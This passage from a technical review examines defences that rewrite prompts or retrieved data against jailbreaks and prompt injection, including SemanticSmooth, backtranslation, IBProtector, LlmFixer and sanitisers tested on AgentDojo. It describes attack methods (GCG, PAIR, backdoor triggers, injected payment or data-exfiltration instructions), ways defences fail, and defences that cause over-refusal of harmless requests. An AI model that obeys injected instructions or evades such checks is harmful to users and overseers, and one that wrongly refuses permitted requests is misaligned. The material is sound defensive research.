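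Ji and colleagues' preprint shows a milder case with a real IFEval prompt for a film review in English and entirely in lower case. Vicuna's summary kept the lower-case requirement but dropped the English one. That would rarely matter, because the model would answer an English prompt in English anyway.

### SemanticSmooth

SemanticSmooth, the defence in both versions of Ji and colleagues' paper, makes several copies of a prompt, as SmoothLLM does, but rewrites them by meaning instead of damaging characters. It has seven ways to rewrite a copy:

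- correct spelling and grammar;
- put all verbs into the past tense;
- replace verbs and nouns with similar words;
- translate the prompt into French (the model still replies in English);
- summarise it;
- paraphrase it;
- lay it out in Markdown, a simple format for headings and lists.

The target model makes these changes, using a separate instruction for each. It then responds to every copy, and GPT-3.5 classifies each reply as a refusal or an answer. As in SmoothLLM, the majority determines which the user receives. Even a user with a harmless prompt therefore receives an answer to one altered copy of it.

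The table gives Ji and colleagues' results for Vicuna, in per cent. The attacks are ones that had been generated against the undefended model.

| Rewriting | IFEval | AlpacaEval | PIQA | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 86.9 | 68.4 | 97.3 | 93.7 |
| Spelling | 42.9 | 81.9 | 66.8 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Past tense | 42.0 | 79.9 | 64.2 | 23.3 | 53.3 |
| Similar words | 37.8 | 74.5 | 63.6 | 12.0 | 51.3 |
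| French | 30.1 | 65.7 | 54.8 | 10.7 | 49.3 |
| Markdown | 35.8 | 60.1 | 52.4 | 6.7 | 31.3 |
| Paraphrase | 40.7 | 76.0 | 49.6 | 15.3 | 44.0 |
| Summary | 29.1 | 63.1 | 58.4 | 5.3 | 26.7 |
| Random mix of all seven | 30.7 | 68.2 | 56.9 | 8.7 | 46.7 |
| Mix chosen by a policy | 44.2 | 84.4 | 67.4 | 4.0 | 22.0 |

The rewritings that stopped more attacks generally reduced benign utility more. Summarising gave the best protection of the seven against both attacks and had the lowest IFEval score. Correcting the spelling reduced utility least, since it leaves a well-typed prompt almost unchanged. It still cut GCG's success rate to 16.7%, because much of a GCG suffix looks like misspelt text and gets corrected.

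Translation into French did almost as badly on IFEval as summarising, possibly because many IFEval constraints concern the wording or format of the text. A request for a reply containing the word "garden" might become a request for one containing "jardin".

The last row avoids most of the trade-off by treating prompts differently. A small network, the policy, reads each prompt and gives every rewriting a probability, and SemanticSmooth draws the rewriting for each copy from those probabilities. The network consists of a ready-made sentence encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and one trainable layer on top. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ that maximise

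$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_a,\;T\sim\pi_\theta(x')}\big[-J(f(T(x')))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_b,\;T\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\big[C(f(T(x)))\big].$$

Here $p_a$ is the distribution of attacks and $p_b$ is the distribution of harmless prompts. The judge's verdict $J$ is 1 for an answer and $-1$ for a refusal, and $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one. The policy therefore receives the same reward for a refused attack as for a correct answer to a harmless prompt. To save computation, the training reward is based on single rewritten copies, without the vote.

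In the preprint, the learned policy mostly used summaries and Markdown for attacks, and spelling correction and the past tense for harmless prompts. The defence reduces performance on harmless prompts so little largely because it leaves them nearly unchanged. In effect, the policy detects attacks and rewrites them more heavily. It would presumably also heavily rewrite a harmless prompt that resembles an attack, such as a long role-playing scene for a novel.

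Even small rewrites can change a prompt's meaning. In the past-tense version of the film-review prompt, "Write" became "Wrote", which turned the request into something like a report of work already done. Spelling correction would ruin a request to find the misspelled word in a list.

There are also reasons to think other deployments would lose more than Vicuna did. In the preprint, the harmless training examples were 50 IFEval prompts, so the policy had been trained on the kind of prompt used to test it. (The researchers kept the training and test prompts separate, but they report testing 541 prompts and give the benchmark's size as 541, which would leave none for training.) The PIQA result is better evidence, if the published version used the same training data. Results also varied by model. Llama-2's IFEval score fell from 44.7% to 31.1% in the preprint, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell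 from 90.4% to 81.9%. GPT-3.5 lost 4.9 points on IFEval and 2.7 on PIQA in the published version.

Running the defence takes a lot of computation. The model runs once to rewrite each copy and once to answer it, so ten copies need 20 runs and ten calls to the judge. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this causes delay and suggest running the copies in parallel.

### Working backwards from the reply

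Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that lets the target model answer the user's original prompt and then guesses what prompt could have led to that answer. An attacker writes the original prompt but controls the reply only indirectly. If the reply is a set of instructions for mail fraud, the guess should be a plain request for such instructions, with no fictional setting or suffix, and a model with safety training ought to refuse it.

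The target model $f$ first replies to the prompt $S$ with $O=f(S)$. If $O$ is a refusal, the user gets a standard refusal. Otherwise a second model, the backtranslator, reads $O$ without seeing $S$ and writes a likely request $S'$. Its instructions tell it to choose the most harmful request if several would fit. The target model then replies to $S'$. If it refuses, the user gets the standard refusal; otherwise the user gets $O$.

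This removes the main risk of paraphrasing. The model would write the housing manager's notice from the full prompt, with its three bullet points and reference number, even if the backtranslator reconstructed that prompt badly. The defence uses the rewritten prompt only to determine whether the manager gets the notice or a refusal.

Bad guesses can therefore cause over-refusal. To reduce it, Wang and colleagues check how well the guess fits the reply, using the average log-probability of the reply's first $N$ tokens:

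$$\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(O_i\mid S',O_1,\dots,O_{i-1}).$$

If $\ell$ is below $-2$ (a geometric mean probability of about 0.14 per token), the defence ignores the guess and returns $O$. The check needs the model's probabilities, so the paper used it only with Llama-2 and Vicuna.

When Vicuna-13B was the target, the average MT-Bench score fell from 6.80 to 6.34 with this check and to 6.11 without it. Nearly all of the loss should come from refusals, since a prompt that isn't refused gets its original reply. If a refusal scores 1, the lowest possible, instead of the average 6.80, then a drop of 0.46 means the defence refused about 8% of the harmless prompts, or six of the 80. Without the check, it would have refused nine or ten.

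The check catches guesses that don't fit the reply, but a guess can fit well and still be unfair to the user. If a user asks which garden plants are dangerous to dogs, the model might answer with a list of toxic plants. A backtranslator that looks for the most harmful explanation of that answer could guess that the user asked for ways to poison a dog. The check could miss this, because the list is also a fairly probable reply to that request.

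Llama-2 lost only 0.10 points and GPT-3.5 only 0.11. Vicuna lost fewer points with paraphrasing than with backtranslation, but the other two models lost slightly more. Against GCG on Vicuna, backtranslation cut the ASR from 92% to 2%, while paraphrasing cut it to 16%. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave it 10 out of 10 for harmfulness, which makes every defence in the comparison look more effective than a lower threshold would.

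These small losses seem hard to reconcile with Hong and colleagues' finding that IFEval scores collapsed under a defence of this kind, with few extra refusals. Wang and colleagues' algorithm can spoil an answer only by refusing, so the version Hong and colleagues tested presumably returned the reply to the reconstructed prompt rather than the original one. If so, nearly all of the drop in scores was avoidable.

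Backtranslation roughly doubles the time an answer takes. On MT-Bench, Vicuna needed 41.6 seconds per prompt with no defence, 45.4 with paraphrasing, 86.9 with backtranslation and 128.1 with SmoothLLM. Most of the extra time goes into the reply to $S'$, which the user never sees. Stopping that reply after 20 tokens, usually enough to recognise a refusal, brought the time down to 49.9 seconds and left the ASR for GCG at 4%.

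### Paraphrased emails for Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested paraphrasing as a defence against prompt injection in its Gemini models. Another language model paraphrased an email that Gemini had retrieved, but not the user's request. The attacks tried to make Gemini send out the user's passport number.

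To test how paraphrasing affects summary quality when there is no attack, they combined 1,000 harmless spam emails with ten prompts and had an internal automated rater score the resulting 10,000 summaries (higher is better). With paraphrasing, the average score rose from 0.287 to 0.305 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0.297 to 0.316 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 0.146 to 0.176 for Gemma-2-9B, a smaller open model.

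Shi and colleagues call the changes in the Gemini scores minimal, and the changes are small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.08. Still, the scores for all three models moved in the same direction. Spam is often badly written, so paraphrasing may have brought it closer to the training distribution.

Summarising spam is close to the easiest test for a paraphraser, because a good summary leaves out most of the email anyway. Shi and colleagues say they expect a significant loss on complicated or detailed text, and that their data might not capture it. For example, a user who asks for the invoice number in an email needs the paraphraser to have copied every digit.

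The paraphraser also adds a delay, because Gemini can't start until the paraphrase is ready. A classifier, by contrast, can examine an email while Gemini works on its answer, and the system can discard the answer if the classifier flags the email. A smaller paraphraser would use less compute, but Shi and colleagues warn that it might miss more of the details.

Sometimes the paraphraser refuses to reword a malicious email, as ChatGPT did with some of Jain and colleagues' prompts. The attack then never reaches Gemini, which Shi and colleagues describe as an extra layer of filtering. This becomes a problem when the paraphraser is stricter than the target model, because it might refuse to reword a harmless email, and the user would get a summary of its apology instead.

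Paraphrasing worked well on Flash against attacks that took no account of the defence. It cut attack success rates from at least 82% to 0% and 1% for two attack methods, and to 40% for a third. These figures do not cover attackers who know about the paraphraser.

### SemanticSmooth in 2026

SemanticSmooth was originally tested on models that are now old. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested it on two newer vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They used eleven attacks that disguise a harmful request, for example as code, in Base64 (a standard way to write data as letters and digits) or as text inside an image. With SemanticSmooth, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded fell from 89% to 81% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 94% to 83% on InternVL3-8B.

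This is a much harsher test than the original, since the attacker gets eleven attempts at every request. The defence is also poorly suited to these attacks, because rewording the text of a prompt doesn't alter a request hidden in an image. Zhang and colleagues at first made the test too easy, because their code gave SemanticSmooth access to the undisguised request, which a real defender wouldn't have. They corrected this before publication.

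The comparison doesn't show how SemanticSmooth alone affects harmless requests, because it wasn't rerun on the final set of harmless prompts. It was, however, combined with the paper's own defence, which transcribes images, restates disguised requests in plain language and has a guard model screen the results. Together the two let through 30% of harmful requests and refused 84% of harmless ones, about the same refusal rate as without SemanticSmooth. The harmless prompts came from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of prompts chosen because models tend to refuse them, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

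In a separate experiment on such borderline prompts, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen transcribe text from images, then passed it to a guard model called WildGuard either word for word or paraphrased. WildGuard blocked 92% of attacks and 69% of harmless prompts when the text was word for word, but 42% of attacks and 46% of harmless prompts when it was paraphrased.

Paraphrasing softened the harmless prompts enough to prevent a third of the wrongful blocks, but it hid the attacks even better. Transcripts of the attacks kept 79.6% of the important words in the original harmful requests, while paraphrases kept only 25.0%. Paraphrasing also lowered the share of attacks that four other guards blocked by 42 to 47 points. The researchers couldn't isolate the effect of rewording on InternVL3 because the model tended to copy the text from the image even when told to paraphrase it.

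## Rewriters trained to keep what the answer needs

A general-purpose paraphraser gets no feedback on which details the target model needs. A developer can instead train a rewriter by running the target model on rewritten prompts and penalising the rewriter when the answers get worse. How much the rewriter worsens answers for ordinary users then depends heavily on which harmless prompts the developer trained it on.

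IBProtector, the 2024 masking defence by Liu and colleagues, is the example that deals most directly with distribution shift. "IB" stands for information bottleneck, the principle of keeping as little of an input as possible while still being able to predict the right output. For a prompt $x$, its shortened version $\tilde x$ and the expected answer $y$, the aim is to minimise

$$\alpha\,I(x;\tilde x)-I(y;\tilde x),$$

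where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one text reveals about another, and $\alpha$ sets how much brevity matters. Nobody can compute these quantities for long texts, so Liu and colleagues replaced them with a loss that a program can calculate.

### How IBProtector chooses tokens

A small language model, TinyLlama-1.1B, reads the prompt, and an extra layer on top of it gives token $t$ a probability $\pi_t$ of staying. The defence makes a random choice for each token with that probability and puts a full stop in place of every token it rejects. With half of the words replaced, a question might change like this:

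> Original: Hi there I was just wondering what time the last train to Leeds leaves on Sundays
>
> Masked: . . . . . . what time . last train to Leeds leaves . Sundays

The masked version keeps everything needed for the answer, but few people write like that. Liu and colleagues replace tokens with a filler instead of deleting them because training needs a gradient at every position, so the text's odd form is partly a by-product of the training method.

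The probability for each token depends only on the text up to that point. This could matter when a user pastes in an email and then asks for the invoice number, because the extractor has to keep or drop the number before it processes the question.

### The four parts of the loss

The compactness term pulls every $\pi_t$ towards a fixed rate $r$, which Liu and colleagues set at 0.5:

$$\mathcal L_M=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\pi_t\big(\log\pi_t-\log r\big)+(1-\pi_t)\big(\log(1-\pi_t)-\log(1-r)\big)\Big].$$

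With $r=0.5$, a token with $\pi_t=0.5$ adds nothing to the loss, one with $\pi_t=0.9$ adds 0.37, and one that is certain to be kept or certain to be dropped adds 0.69. The term therefore penalises any firm decision rather than pushing the prompt to be as short as possible, so the extractor should be firm only about tokens that affect the answer.

The continuity term penalises masks that switch on and off from one token to the next:

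$$\mathcal L_{\text{con}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}|\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t|.$$

Four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.2, while the same probabilities in the order 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.6. The loss therefore favours keeping whole phrases, though changing its weight made little difference in practice.

The other two terms involve the target model $f$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{info}}=-\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})+K,$$

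where $K$, the KL term, is the sum from the first section that measures how far the model's predictions after the masked prompt differ from those after the full one.

The first sum is small when the masked prompt makes the expected answer probable. The expected answer is the correct one for a trivia question and a refusal for an attack. Minimising this sum alone might train the extractor to leave an odd pattern of tokens that triggers the expected answer without preserving the request. The KL term discourages that by penalising any change in the predictions.

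For a harmless prompt, the two sums work together, because the model usually answers the full prompt well. For an attack, they conflict, at least at the start of the reply, because the full prompt makes the model likely to comply, while the expected answer is a refusal. The KL term therefore protects ordinary users but reduces safety somewhat.

The total loss is $\mathcal L_{\text{info}}+\alpha(\mathcal L_M+\lambda\mathcal L_{\text{con}})$, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$. Training updates only the extractor, but the extractor must share a tokeniser with the target model, and training needs that model's gradients, so the method can't be used with models available only through an interface. Liu and colleagues outline a reinforcement-learning version for those models but didn't test it.

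### Results on 2023 models

For each target model, they trained an extractor on 400 PAIR attacks, 400 GCG attacks and 400 TriviaQA questions. The table gives percentages for attacks generated beforehand against the undefended models, and for 230 other TriviaQA questions.

| Defence | Vicuna-13B: ASR, PAIR | Vicuna-13B: ASR, GCG | Vicuna-13B: benign answering rate | Llama-2-7B: ASR, PAIR | Llama-2-7B: ASR, GCG | Llama-2-7B: benign answering rate |
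|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 82.5 | 97.8 | 67.5 | 27.5 | 98.7 |
| SmoothLLM | 68.3 | 24.2 | 90.9 | 43.3 | 4.2 | 95.2 |
| SemanticSmooth | 20.0 | 1.7 | 95.7 | 40.8 | 10.0 | 96.5 |
| IBProtector | 19.2 | 1.7 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 0.8 | 97.0 |

SmoothLLM ran with a single copy of each prompt, so it had no multiple responses to vote over, and SemanticSmooth used only summaries. On Vicuna, IBProtector answered only two more of the 230 questions than SemanticSmooth. It was faster, averaging 4.9 seconds per prompt against 9.3 for SemanticSmooth. The undefended models took 4.6 seconds.

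IBProtector also worked against types of attack it hadn't been trained on. Against a mixture of AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and a third method, it cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 88.6% to 18.9%, while SmoothLLM cut it only to 81.1%. A test with ciphers is less convincing, because Liu and colleagues applied each defence to the plain request and then encoded the result, whereas a real defender would receive the request already encoded.

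The number of benign questions Vicuna answered fell from 225 to 222. Liu and colleagues counted a question as refused if the reply contained any of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry". The test was fairly easy because its questions came from the same dataset as the harmless training prompts.

Trivia questions are well suited to masking because they often contain more clues than are needed to answer them. One asks for an American food and lists about a dozen ingredients. IBProtector cut "cornmeal" to "meal" and "peppers" to "ppers", among other damage, and the model still correctly answered "hush puppies". A request to scale the recipe for seven people would not have had these spare clues.

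In another of the paper's examples, PAIR had produced a request with nothing harmful left in it, from a content creator who wanted to reach a large audience online. Without a defence, Llama-2 gave ordinary marketing advice. After IBProtector removed "content" and part of "creator", Llama-2 replied that the question was unclear and could be harmful. The phrase list would count this reply as a stopped attack, but a real user with that question would have lost a useful answer.

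### Changing only the filler

To see whether the full stop mattered, Liu and colleagues tried other fillers. Percentages again:

| Filler | Vicuna-13B: benign answering rate | Vicuna-13B: ASR, PAIR | Llama-2-7B: benign answering rate | Llama-2-7B: ASR, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 96.5 | 19.2 | 97.0 | 16.7 |
| Exclamation mark | 96.1 | 16.7 | 95.7 | 10.8 |
| Unknown-word token | 92.6 | 12.5 | 92.2 | 8.3 |
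| Space | 92.6 | 5.8 | 97.8 | 28.3 |
| Random tokens | 89.6 | 2.5 | 67.4 | 1.7 |

Llama-2 answered 223 of the 230 questions with full stops but only 155 with random tokens. Liu and colleagues suggest that the random tokens put the prompt out of distribution.

The design of the experiment favours that reading. If the extractor masks the same tokens whichever filler it uses, the prompt keeps the same information in every run, and only the form of the gaps changes. (They don't say whether they retrained the extractor for each filler, which could have changed the masks.)

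Besides being unfamiliar, random tokens can mislead the model. Some are whole words, which can add a false clue to a question or make it seem to be about something else. They also make missing text harder to notice than a row of full stops does, because the model may take a random word in the middle of a sentence as part of the question.

The unknown-word token is a better test of unfamiliarity alone. It carries no meaning, and models in the Llama family almost never encounter it, because their tokeniser can encode any unusual character as bytes. Compared with full stops, it lowered the answering rate by about four points on Vicuna and five on Llama-2. Distribution shift probably explains a loss of about that size. The further 25 points that Llama-2 lost with random tokens could easily come from misleading words.

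Llama-2 also seems to have refused more readily than Vicuna when a prompt looked garbled. Random tokens lowered Vicuna's answering rate by only seven points. This version of Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so the two models had the same kind of pretraining, and the gap more likely comes from later training, although Vicuna was also the larger model. Since the answering rate counts refusals, it doesn't measure how often either model misread a question and answered it anyway.

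On both models, no filler that lowered PAIR's attack success rate raised the answering rate. Both rates are determined by the same list of phrases, so a reply such as "I'm sorry, I don't understand" counts as a stopped attack if the prompt was an attack and as a refusal if it was an ordinary question. Some of the extra protection from odd fillers probably comes from confusing the model.

Liu and colleagues ran one test across all their measures and found no significant difference between fillers ($p=0.54$). That test ranks each filler on safety and answering rate together, so a filler that does well on one and badly on the other gets an average rank. The result is weak evidence about the answering rate alone, where a difference of 68 questions is far too large to be chance.

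They chose the full stop, though they worried that it might be out of distribution for other target models. An extractor trained on Vicuna-13B still stopped many attacks on several other models, including GPT-4. But they reported only attack success rate (ASR) for those models, which doesn't measure the effect on harmless prompts, where the concern matters most.

### When the attacker can try again

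The results so far are for attacks prepared against the undefended model. Liu and colleagues also let PAIR revise its prompts against the defended system, for up to 20 rounds on each of 50 harmful requests. With IBProtector, the ASR on Vicuna was 52%, compared with 92% undefended, and the average number of rounds rose from 6.1 to 15.6. On Llama-2, the ASR fell from 52% to 36%.

SmoothLLM gave no protection in this test, with an ASR of 96% on Vicuna, and SemanticSmooth gave little, with 86%. IBProtector gave the most protection but still failed on about half of the requests. PAIR uses only the model's replies, not the extractor's gradients, so an attacker with a copy of the extractor might do better.

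### Learning to paraphrase from a larger model

Liu and colleagues suggest that a future version should produce fluent text instead of fragments. A developer can get fluent text by training a small model to imitate a larger paraphraser, a technique called distillation. In *Text Laundering*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues collected 10,000 sentences from the internet, had ChatGPT paraphrase each one, and trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the results. Distillation lets a company run the defence on its own computers and keep its data private.

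The training set contained no attacks and involved no target model. GPT-2 learned to imitate ChatGPT's writing, with no penalty for dropping a word that a particular task needed. It learned only from ChatGPT's text, because the interface didn't supply the probability of each word.

Jiang and colleagues tested the result on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, not chat models. Some of the attacks were backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with a classifier's training so that a chosen trigger produces a chosen label. For one BERT classifier trained on AG News, the trigger was the string "cf". Paraphrasing with GPT-2 reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 4.75%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean text from 94.5% to 88.1%. Another backdoor used the style of the Bible as its trigger. Paraphrasing reduced that attack's success rate on AG News only from 89.7% to 65.7%, and clean accuracy fell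 by 10.7 points.

They put the loss of clean accuracy at under 1% against TextFooler and two similar attacks, but their own table shows larger losses in those tests. GPT-2 lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 to 8.8 points, and even ChatGPT lowered it by 4.3 points in one case. Since classifiers need so few of the words, losses of this size suggest that GPT-2 damaged the text badly, and a chat model would presumably suffer more from the damage.

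Jiang and colleagues suggest distribution shift as one possible cause of the lost accuracy. Paraphrasers tend to make text more formal, which could move it further from the examples a classifier was trained on, such as tweets or snippets of film reviews. The results don't fit this explanation very well. In the tests with TextFooler and similar attacks, the largest loss was on AG News, which is already fairly formal, while ChatGPT's paraphrases of film reviews in one dataset raised accuracy by about two points. ChatGPT generally did less damage than GPT-2, so poor paraphrasing by the smaller model seems more likely to explain most of the loss.

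An earlier rewriter called ATINTER, trained on data from the task itself, lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 to 2.1 points in the same tests, but it generally stopped fewer attacks.

### Rewording harmless requests that look harmful

A rewriter can also help ordinary users by making a harmless request clearer to an overcautious model. In *LlmFixer*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one for models that already have some other defence. Its main purpose is to undo over-refusal, and they don't present it as a defence against jailbreaks.

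They started with a version of GPT-2 and fine-tuned it on a dataset of rewritten questions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, where each training prompt came with a label, harmless or harmful, and a standard response. The defended model replied to the rewritten prompt, and the reward had two parts:

- The rewriter earned 1 if the model answered a harmless prompt or refused a harmful one, and 0 otherwise.
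- If the model answered a harmless prompt, the rewriter also earned a score for how closely the answer's wording matched the standard response. In all other cases it got the midpoint of the scale.

(The paper's formulas for these two parts can't both be right as printed, because one needs the label 1 to mean harmful and the other needs it to mean harmless.)

When the model wrongly refused a harmless prompt, training also barred the rewriter from using sensitive words. "How do I kill a process that has frozen?" might then become "How do I stop a process that has frozen?", which asks for the same thing. But a user who asks what the Unix command `kill -9` does needs the word "kill" to stay. Yu and colleagues note that blocking too many words can change a prompt's meaning.

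The full system also adds a small network inside the target model, so the version without that network is the fairest test of rewriting. The table compares this version with four existing defences on Vicuna-7B. VagueEval is a set of harmless prompts containing words that often occur in harmful ones. JustEval contains more general requests, and its quality score is an average of GPT-4's marks out of 5.

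| Existing defence | Refused on VagueEval, no rewriter | Refused on VagueEval, with rewriter | Quality on JustEval, no rewriter | Quality on JustEval, with rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD | 17% | 5% | 4.25 | 4.29 |
| PAT | 48% | 25% | 3.76 | 3.88 |
| SafeDecoding | 11% | 7% | 4.28 | 4.29 |
| MoGU | 13% | 4% | 4.08 | 4.10 |

Refusals fell with all four defences, and answer quality didn't get worse on this measure, although overall scores like this one and MT-Bench's can fail to reflect a missing detail. Across five attacks on each defence, the ASR fell in ten of the 20 cases, stayed the same in eight, and rose by at most three points in two. This is encouraging because a rewriter that removes sensitive words could have helped attackers disguise their requests.

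### Training during an attack

Attack methods such as PAIR keep revising a prompt until it works, so they can adapt to a rewriter that stays fixed. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) proposed a rewriter that keeps learning while people use it.

The training begins with attacks alone. A small language model learns to turn each jailbreak back into the plain harmful request behind it. Harmless prompts come in at the next stage, reinforcement learning, which uses questions and human-written answers from a dataset called OASST1. If $y$ is the target model's reply to the rewritten prompt, $y_r$ the reference answer, $y_d$ a standard refusal and $S$ a similarity score from 0 to 1, the reward for a harmless prompt is

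$$R=S(y,y_r)-\max\Big(\frac{S(y,y_d)-S(y_r,y_d)}{1-S(y_r,y_d)+\varepsilon},\,0\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first part rewards a reply that resembles the reference answer. The second is a penalty that applies only if the reply resembles a refusal more than the reference answer does. For attacks, $y_r$ and $y_d$ swap places.

Once the system is in use, it treats any prompt that the target model refuses as harmful and trains the rewriter to make that refusal stronger. It updates every five prompts and mixes in harmless and harmful examples from the earlier training so that the rewriter doesn't forget them. Because an attacker may send hundreds of similar prompts, the system also splits each gradient $g$ into a part $g^{\parallel}$ along the average direction of past updates and a remainder $g^{\perp}$, and uses

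$$g'=0.01\,g^{\parallel}+g^{\perp}.$$

This almost cancels repeated pushes in the same direction. Without it, the ASR on Llama 3 rose by 10.9 points.

The attacks targeted the defended systems, and the rewriter's earlier training excluded the attack method being tested. PAIR succeeded on 98% of requests to Llama-3-70B with no defence, 90% with paraphrasing, 61% with the trained rewriter and 31% when the rewriter kept learning. On GPT-4o mini, the corresponding figures were 69%, 66%, 43% and 30%.

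Kaneko and colleagues used perplexity against the reference answers, where lower is better, to measure how much rewriting hurts performance on harmless prompts. Perplexity here presumably means how improbable each human-written answer is under the target model, given the rewritten prompt.

| Defence | GPT-4o mini | OLMo-2-13B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Paraphrasing | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
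| SmoothLLM | 9.2 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| Trained rewriter | 5.7 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Trained rewriter, still learning | 5.9 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

The trained rewriter did better than no defence, which suggests that rewriting can make harmless prompts easier for a model to answer, perhaps by moving them closer to the training distribution. But the rewriter had been trained to produce replies resembling OASST1 answers, and the test used other OASST1 answers. The rewriter may have learned to ask for replies in that style.

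Perplexity also rises very little when the rewriter loses a detail. Suppose a reference answer has 100 tokens and the rewriter drops a number from the prompt, so that the model's probability for the matching token in the answer falls from 0.5 to 0.005. Perplexity rises by a factor of $100^{1/100}\approx1.05$, from 6.8 to about 7.1. A slightly better match in style across the other 99 tokens would hide the error.

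Continued learning also risks reinforcing mistaken refusals. If the target model wrongly refuses a nurse's question about overdoses, the system treats the question as an attack and trains the rewriter to get similar questions refused. The old harmless examples work against this, and perplexity rose by only about 0.2 when learning continued. However, perplexity on reference answers doesn't measure refusals, so it would be a poor way to detect the problem.

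## Removing instructions from retrieved text and tool outputs

Nearly all the rewriters described so far change the user's own prompt. Against prompt injection, a defence can pass on the request exactly as the user typed it and clean only the data, such as a web page, an email or a program's output. If $u$ is the request and $x$ the data, the target model's reply is

$$f(u,\,T(x,u)).$$

The rewriter $T$ may use the request to select what to keep, but it changes only $x$. Researchers often call this kind of rewriter a sanitiser.

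Rewriting only retrieved text and tool outputs leaves the user's word limits and bullet points intact, but it can damage the data, which may contain facts that the request depends on.

Most of this work concerns agents, which are language models that use tools, such as programs that search a mailbox or make a bank transfer. An agent calls a tool and uses the result to choose its next step, repeating this until the task is finished. An injected instruction can therefore cause an action, such as a payment to a stranger, as well as a bad answer.

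### Task utility and attack success in AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, gives an agent 97 tasks in four simulated settings: banking, the chat service Slack, travel booking and an office workspace. Pairing the tasks with injected instructions produces 949 attack cases. Researchers report the attack success rate (ASR) and task utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes. They measure utility both with and without attacks.

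Utility is usually lower under attack than without one, because an agent that follows an injected instruction often neglects the user's task. A sanitiser can therefore reduce utility when there is no attack and still raise it when there is one.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that GPT-4o with no defence completed 83.0% of tasks when it wasn't under attack. The benchmark's standard attack, which presents the injected text as an important message to deal with first, reduced task completion to 50.0% and succeeded in 57.7% of cases. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, measured a 42.2% attack success rate for the same attack on GPT-4o, so figures from different studies can't be compared closely.

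### An instruction that the task needs

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the roofer's invoice, which is in the user's inbox. A sanitiser that deletes instructions might change the email like this:

> Original: The repair is finished. The total is £480. Please pay it to account 55310926 by Friday.
>
> Cleaned: The repair is finished. The total is £480.

The cleaned email reads normally but no longer contains the account number. The agent has to ask the user for it or give up, unless it takes an account number from another message, which would be worse.

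An attacker would write the last sentence in much the same way, with a different number, so the wording alone isn't enough to determine whether a sanitiser should delete it. Knowing that the user asked for a payment helps, but a fraudulent invoice would also fit that request.

AgentDojo includes an email titled "TODOs for the week" that consists mostly of commands. Wang and colleagues cite it as a reason not to delete every imperative sentence in the data.

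### Deleting a passage or writing the data out again

Some sanitisers cut out a passage and leave the rest of the data unchanged. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), designed for long documents, works this way. It gives the data to a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, and tells it to follow any instructions in the text. The model generates a single token. PISanitizer then examines the attention weights, which indicate how much each token of the data contributed to the new one.

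Every layer of the model has several attention heads, each with its own weights. If $a_k^{lh}$ is the weight on token $k$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and each layer has $H$ heads, the token's score is

$$s_k=\max_{l}\ \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_k^{lh}.$$

Taking the maximum over layers preserves a strong signal in one layer that averaging would dilute. PISanitizer smooths the scores along the text, finds the peaks and groups any that are within about ten tokens of each other. It deletes the group with the highest score if that score is above a threshold. It repeats the whole process up to five times in case the data contains several injections.

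This puts an attacker in a difficult position, since an instruction that strongly influences the model should also receive high scores.

DataFilter, by Wang and colleagues, writes out the data again from beginning to end. It is a fine-tuned version of the same Llama model that reads the request and the data and generates a clean copy. The training loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(x_{\text{clean}}\mid u,x),$$

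where $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the data without the injection. The researchers started with 19,000 instruction examples that came with some data. They included each one unchanged, so that the filter would learn to copy harmless text, and made three more versions with an instruction from another example inserted.

Early versions of DataFilter left out the injection but then made up a continuation of the text. To prevent this, the researchers shortened or removed the harmless data in 35% of the injected examples, which taught the filter to stop where the data stops. They also added an end marker because the filter sometimes repeated itself endlessly. When a tool returns JSON, DataFilter cleans each field name and value separately, since filtering the whole string could break the syntax.

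With GPT-4o as the agent, DataFilter cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 42.2% to 0.2%. Wang and colleagues report that utility stayed within one or two points of the undefended model's on AgentDojo and AlpacaEval 2. The AlpacaEval result may understate the loss of utility, because only 208 of the 805 prompts have a data part for the filter to change. A one-point drop overall could mean a drop of about four points on those prompts.

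Longer documents caused much larger losses. Geng and colleagues ran both sanitisers on six tasks with no attack, using Llama-3.1-8B as the target model. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the scoring method depends on the task.

| Task | No defence | PISanitizer | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a research paper | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Questions across several documents | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
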